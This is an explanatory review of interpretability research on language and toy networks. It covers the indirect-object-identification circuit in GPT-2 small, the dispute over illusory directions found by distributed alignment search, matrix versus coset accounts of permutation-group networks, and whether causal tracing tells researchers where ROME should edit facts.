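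*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a related asymmetry by following the position signal along one path, from the induction heads in layer 5 through S-Inhibition Head 8.6 to Name Mover 9.9. It split the Name Mover's attention to the second name into contributions from pairs of features, and a handful of interpretable pairs accounted for the attention along this path. When the wrong name comes first, the second name is the right answer, and part of head 8.6's output increases attention to it. The published account describes the S-Inhibition heads only as turning attention away from the wrong name, so both the account and the heads' name are incomplete for this name order.

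*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) also found the two signals that Wang and colleagues had attributed to the S-Inhibition Heads. It used features defined in advance for three properties of each sentence: the right name, the repeated name and the order of the names. It measured which of these features reach the query of Name Mover 10.0, which determines where that head attends. The S-Inhibition Heads contributed the order and the repeated name, but nothing significant about the right name.

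The Name Movers in layer 9 send the correct name to head 10.0, so this head works partly from an answer the other two have already computed. The three heads therefore aren't independent copies of one mechanism. Because the researchers chose the three properties beforehand, the method can confirm that a head carries them but can't discover other signals.

### How a patch can use a direction the network doesn't

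Another way to look inside a component is to patch a single direction in its activations and leave the rest alone. If a is the activation on one sentence, b the activation on another, and v a direction of length 1, patching from a into b along v gives

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction v whose patch does most to change the network's answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a patch can succeed even when the network makes no use of v, and therefore that a successful patch isn't enough to show that the network stores the relevant information along v.

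A two-dimensional example is enough to make their argument. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. On real sentences, the first coordinate is 1 when the right name comes first and −1 when it comes second, while the second coordinate is always 0. The first coordinate is disconnected because it tracks the right name's position but doesn't affect the answer, and the second is dormant because it could affect the answer but never varies.

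Suppose b = (1, 0) and a = (−1, 0), and we patch along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71). The projections are v·a = −0.71 and v·b = 0.71, so v·a − v·b = −1.41. Multiplying this difference by v gives (−1, −1), so the patched activation is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

| What the researcher replaces | Activation afterwards | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
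| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It copies the difference in the disconnected coordinate into the dormant one, so later layers receive a value that no real sentence produces. If that value, −1, happens to favour the other name, the patched direction appears to be where the network stores the order of the names. Gradient descent tends to find such mixtures because they produce the effect it is optimising for. Makelov and colleagues proved that the effect is largest when the two parts are mixed equally.

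### The test on the position signal

Makelov and colleagues looked for this illusion in the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal at the last token, and the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10 read it. The layer 8 MLP is between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They held out a sentence template and half of the names, objects and places for testing.

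They also computed a third, "gradient" direction without using the model's answers. It is the direction in the residual stream that most shifts the three Name Movers' attention from one name to the other.

Each patch came from the same sentence with the names in the other order, so a successful patch should switch the model's answer to the wrong name. The fall in logit difference is 100% when the model no longer prefers either name, more than 100% when it prefers the wrong one, and negative when the patch strengthens its preference for the right one.

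| What the team patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
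| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation did nothing to flip the answer, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so they have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes don't affect the output. The direction DAS found was a nearly equal mix of a part in this null space and a part that affects the output, as the proof predicts. Removing the null-space part eliminated most of the effect.

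The team also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and had DAS search the random layer for a direction, adding the effect of each patch to the real layer's output. The direction DAS found lowered the logit difference even more. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the success must come from the layer's position, not its computation. This is the best evidence that the MLP direction is an illusion.

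The two residual-stream directions passed the same checks. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, although only one was found by optimising the model's answers. The S-Inhibition Heads were also the only heads whose output along the DAS direction differed between the two name orders, which supports the role that Wang and colleagues gave them. Makelov and colleagues therefore still recommend DAS, but on the residual stream, which every update at a token position must pass through, and with the result checked by some means other than its effect on the answer.

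### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". They first criticize the test that compares a direction with the same direction minus its ignored part, arguing that it rejects generally accepted directions.

Their example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used to illustrate the problem. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. If the input is 1, patching the third value from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two values instead gives (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5 because 2·2 + 1 = 5, but by the illusory route.

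Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third value, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that both sides consider genuine.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the leftover vector at its shortened length, but the patching formula needs a vector of length 1. With the leftover rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make things worse, but it makes the result better.) The example still exposes a weakness in the test, because the illusory diagonal passes too. This network outputs a single number, so every direction that affects the output becomes the same one once the ignored part is removed,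 and the test can't distinguish genuine directions from illusory ones. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so directions can still differ after the ignored part is removed.

More generally, the activations that real inputs produce fill only some region of the space, and nothing forces that region to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation will therefore usually have an ignored part. Wu and colleagues conclude that Makelov's team found a fact about the geometry of representations, which interpretability methods ought to reveal. This is a good objection to treating any ignored part as suspect, but it is weaker against the MLP result, where the ignored part supplied most of the effect and the layer as a whole had none.

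They also interpret the MLP result as DAS simply failing to find anything. Only 4.2% of answers flipped, compared with around 85% in one of their studies of another model. In their view, the fall in logit difference can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model behaves as before.

That is true of a model that is almost undecided, but GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these sentences is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name. A fall of 46.7% from there leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that circuits spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter without flipping the answer alone. Three components with this effect would together flip it. The two teams also disagree about how much information the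 MLP's activations carry about the order of the names. Wu and colleagues take the 4% as a sign that they carry hardly any. Makelov and colleagues find that the ignored part of the DAS direction clearly separates the two orders, so the information is present, but in a part of the activations that later layers don't read.

Wu and colleagues raise two more objections, both to the supporting evidence. The first is that Makelov's team plotted how far activations spread along each part of the MLP direction, and such plots can't establish what causes the answer. As an example, they cite a paper by Huang and colleagues on OpenAI's neuron explanations, which four of Wu's team co-wrote. This objection doesn't affect the patching results in the table. The second is that in another experiment, on factual recall, DAS learned each direction from only one pair of facts, so the direction may encode only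 "give the other answer".

Wu and colleagues ran DAS on IOI and got nearly the same numbers, flipping about 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Most of the signal appears in the attention part of layer 8, since the success rate rises from 11% before the layer to 69% after it. Among that layer's heads, leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the success rate most, and both are S-Inhibition Heads in the published circuit. But neither head flipped any answers alone, and together they flipped fewer than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over all the heads in the layer. By their opponents' reasoning, a head that flips nothing may still carry part of the signal. He and colleagues later redirected the answer in 90% of cases using only three S-Inhibition Heads, one of them in layer 7.

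### What is still in dispute

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. Wu's team would count a pathway that only a patch can activate as "latent causal structure", a real property of the network. Makelov's team wants to explain what the network does on real inputs, where the pathway has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their position depends on a choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the tiny network's hidden layer makes the diagonal the coordinate that carries the signal, and the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" then apply to other directions. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Makelov and colleagues consider this unnatural because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs, but that is a judgement about what makes a good explanation, which an experiment cannot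 prove.

They also couldn't rule out that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel each other. Copy suppression shows that a network's components can work against each other. They think cancellation is unlikely because the two signals would have to match almost exactly, and because, by their argument, an apparent signal would show up in every MLP between two communicating components, whether or not the layer does anything.

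Later researchers have mostly treated the illusion as a risk to guard against. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, instead of those whose patches have the largest effect. The two-dimensional example shows why this should help. On real sentences, the projections on the two diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), are always equal, so the diagonals are completely dependent and the method would not separate them. The paper also patches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise.

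Other work has tried to identify which side effects of a patch matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as patching in a transformed set of coordinates, and reserves some of them for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, called the behavioural null-space. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) distinguishes harmless changes, which stay within that null-space, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. It also points out that a DAS patch never moves an activation further than replacing the whole activation would. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonal patch moves the activation by 1.41, compared with 2 for the full replacement. Checking that patched activations have a normal size therefore won't expose the illusion.

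*Whose Effect Is It?* compares the effect of a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. The MLP direction fails this test, with an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the full activation. But the residual-stream DAS direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated, also exceeds its benchmark, at 140.7% against 123.6%. This direction can influence all the later heads, not just the three Name Movers, which Makelov and colleagues had suggested is why it does better than the gradient direction. But the full activation reaches the same heads, so this wouldn't explain why the DAS direction exceeds it too. The gradient direction, which wasn't optimised to change the answer, stayed below the benchmark at 111.5%. Part of the DAS direction's effect therefore probably comes from the optimisation, even where the direction is genuine.

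## Two further cases: group arithmetic and fact editing

Researchers have also revised claims about small networks that multiply permutations and where language models store facts. In the permutation case, the correct output for every input is known in advance, yet in 2023 two teams gave incompatible descriptions of the same kind of network.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. Doing one permutation and then another gives another permutation, called their product, and ab means "first b, then a". The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅. A group is a set of elements that combine in this way, in which one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock face also form a group under addition.

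Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to predict the product of two group elements, mainly in S₅. Their main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = w(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU[lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)]

Neuron i adds a number for a to a number for b and applies ReLU to the sum, and uᵢ(c) is the neuron's weight for the answer c. The networks first memorised the training pairs and only much later answered new pairs correctly, which suggests that they had learned a general method. The team wanted to know whether networks trained on the same task learn the same method.

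They proposed that the networks use matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For example, the six permutations of three objects correspond to the six ways of rotating or reflecting an equilateral triangle onto itself, and each of these is a 2×2 matrix. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
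3. For each candidate c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

In the triangle example, the trace is 2 when c is the right answer and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the right answer gets the highest score.

In the S₅ network the team studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices, and the "sign" representation is a single number, +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The team could recover ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations. When they removed the standard representation's ρ(ab), the loss, the error measure that training minimises, rose from 0.000002 to 7.55. Guessing evenly among the 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79. They reported the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, although the representations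 varied between networks, and they released their code with a demonstration notebook.

### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues rebuilt this setup and trained their own networks, 128 on S₅ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. They concluded that the networks use cosets to narrow down the answer rather than multiplying matrices.

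The six permutations of three objects illustrate what a coset is. Let H be the two that leave object 3 in place, one that changes nothing and one that swaps 1 and 2. Multiplying both on the left by a permutation g gives the left coset gH, the two permutations that send 3 to the same place as g does. Multiplying both on the right by a permutation k gives the right coset Hk, the two permutations that send the same object to 3 as k does. If a is in gH and b is in Hk, then ab is in gHk, which also has two members, so knowing these cosets narrows ab from six candidates to two.

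Suppose that b sends 1 to 3 and a sends 3 to 2. Then ab sends 1 to 2, and only two of the six permutations do that. If b also sends 2 to 1 and a leaves 1 in place, then ab sends 2 to 1 as well, so ab must be the permutation that swaps 1 and 2.

The neurons in Stander's networks work by elimination. One of the team's examples is an S₅ neuron that, in the notation used here, tests whether ab sends 5 to 1. That happens only if b sends 5 to some object m and a sends m to 1.

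| Object m | Neuron's number for a, if a sends m to 1 | Neuron's number for b, if b sends 5 to m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when both columns refer to the same m. If the neuron is active, ab does not send 5 to 1, and the neuron raises the scores of all answers that also do not send 5 to 1. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Together, the tests for all 25 pairs of objects identify the product.

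Stander and colleagues found this structure after noticing that one neuron took only a few distinct values. For each neuron, they then searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one whose cosets matched it best. In a typical network, 24 of the 128 neurons missed a strict cut-off, and removing them left accuracy at 100%.

Stander's team argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. The triangle example shows why the scores can't distinguish the two accounts. The trace of the matrix for a permutation is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace for abc⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these agreements produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices. The team could not find the matrices in the weights, except for the sign representation, and found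 no evidence that the neurons multiply them.

### One structure behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained another 100 networks on S₅ and found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who defended DAS.) Each neuron's numbers come from a single representation, as Chughtai's team had reported, and are constant on cosets, as Stander's team had reported. Neither property implies the other. A function that is constant on cosets normally mixes several representations, so being constant on cosets doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one.

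Both accounts were also incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how a layer of ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. The coset account requires a neuron's two numbers to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of numbers meet this requirement, and some would also nearly cancel in the wrong cases. It also leaves the output weights mostly unspecified and ignores the term w(c), which is large in practice.

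The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices permute among themselves. In the triangle example these are the three arrows from the centre to the corners, and in the standard representation of S₅ they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Choosing a direction and measuring how far each vector extends along it gives one number per object, v₁ to v₅. These are the numbers in the neuron table, and in a well-behaved network all the neurons for a representation share the same direction. For the standard representation, Wu and colleagues' formula reduces to a penalty for each candidate:

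penalty(c) = Σⱼ ReLU[v at a⁻¹(c(j)) − v at b(j)]

Here b(j) is the object that b sends j to, and a⁻¹(c(j)) is the object that a sends to c(j). If c = ab, these are the same object for every j, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong c, the two lists contain the same numbers in a different order, so if the numbers are all distinct, at least one difference is positive. In the three-object example, with v = (1, 0, −1), the candidate that only the second coset fact ruled out gets a penalty of 1.

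The same structure explains a puzzling result in the original paper, that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. The standard representation needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. As when Nanda relabelled the Othello board, the original measurements held up but their interpretation changed.

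### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. The obvious way to establish accuracy is to run all 14,400 input pairs, which takes no understanding. A correct explanation should allow a shortcut, which they call a compact proof:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute its margin M, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. In their account the penalty depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so M is the same for every input pair and one run is enough.
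3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit L on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones to the right answer's disadvantage.
4. Count the pairs for which M is greater than L. The real network must be right on these, because the differences are too small to close the gap.

A wrong explanation makes L large, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy, so it can't inflate the result. The team could therefore run the automated search for each network's vector sets several times and keep the best result without biasing the test.

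| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Vector sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. In many of the failures, the team found that the neurons didn't share one direction or that some of the pairs were missing. Without such networks the average was 91.7%, though the team had looked for deviations where the guarantee was poor. On the even permutations of five objects, 78% of networks deviated. The claim by Chughtai and colleagues that all their networks use one algorithm was therefore too strong, or at least nobody has yet described an algorithm that covers them all.

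The 0% result doesn't refute the coset account, because the program must use the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made more worst-case assumptions than necessary. They didn't build such a program for the matrix account, which doesn't explain the ReLU step.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so these networks can't be using cosets.

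| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ (Stander) | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 (Wu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of a's numbers only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

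Every change had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict. Stander's team had considered this especially strong evidence, but the loss fell in the modulo 53 networks as well. Wu's team explains this by writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2. The x parts cancel across the neurons, so using |x| roughly doubles the useful signal. The interventions could have disproved the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

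Both reanalysis teams trained new networks with the same architecture instead of using the originals, so a difference in training could in principle explain a disagreement. That is unlikely for the main findings, because Wu's networks had both properties the earlier teams reported.

### Where a language model stores a fact

Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the model retrieves such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

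1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activation at one token and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

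They tested this by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the last weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k (the neurons' activations) into a value v (the MLP's output). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key k* for the Space Needle, searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

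Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common, and including it keeps the change to other stored facts small. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The team took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. It also released its code and CounterFact, a new dataset of false facts.

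### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng's team had compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them one fact at a time. If tracing points to layer 17 for a fact, editing that fact should work best around layer 17.

They used Meng's methods and CounterFact on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and repeated the test on GPT-2 XL. No retraining was involved. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For many of these, tracing pointed to layers outside the range of 4 to 9 that the existing methods edit. At each of nine layers they calculated two numbers per fact:

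tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p normal − p noisy)

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The tracing effect uses the probability of the true answer, and the rewrite score uses the probability of the new, false answer. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more information. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

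ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The 94.7% figure is probably mainly due to how badly edits work in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left related facts unchanged. They also tried three more editing methods and four further versions of the task, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

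| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

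Across these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, though much of the variation remained unexplained. The clearest link appeared in fact forcing, which copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

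### What this means for causal tracing

Hase and colleagues interpret the result as showing that where a model carries information, which causal tracing is meant to identify, is a different question from where an edit will have the most effect. The result doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the information is. Tracing may also have helped choose the token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere, although Hase's team did not check this fact by fact.

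They tentatively suggest that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the other layers add to the residual stream. Meng's team had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, which fits the finding that the exact layer matters little. The conjecture doesn't cover edits that work in the first layer or in layer 25.

The weaker part of the original paper is its inference that a fact is stored where it can be successfully edited. If ROME can insert a fact almost anywhere, its success in the middle layers is not evidence that the model stored the old fact there. The same problem affects other studies that confirm a location by changing the model there and observing the expected effect, unless they also show that the change works less well elsewhere.

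Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English prompts, two models and a few methods that edit MLPs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer language model, cites their finding as a reason to test edits directly. It first traces where the model recalls facts, then compares edits across layers and at three weight matrices instead of relying on the trace to choose where to edit.
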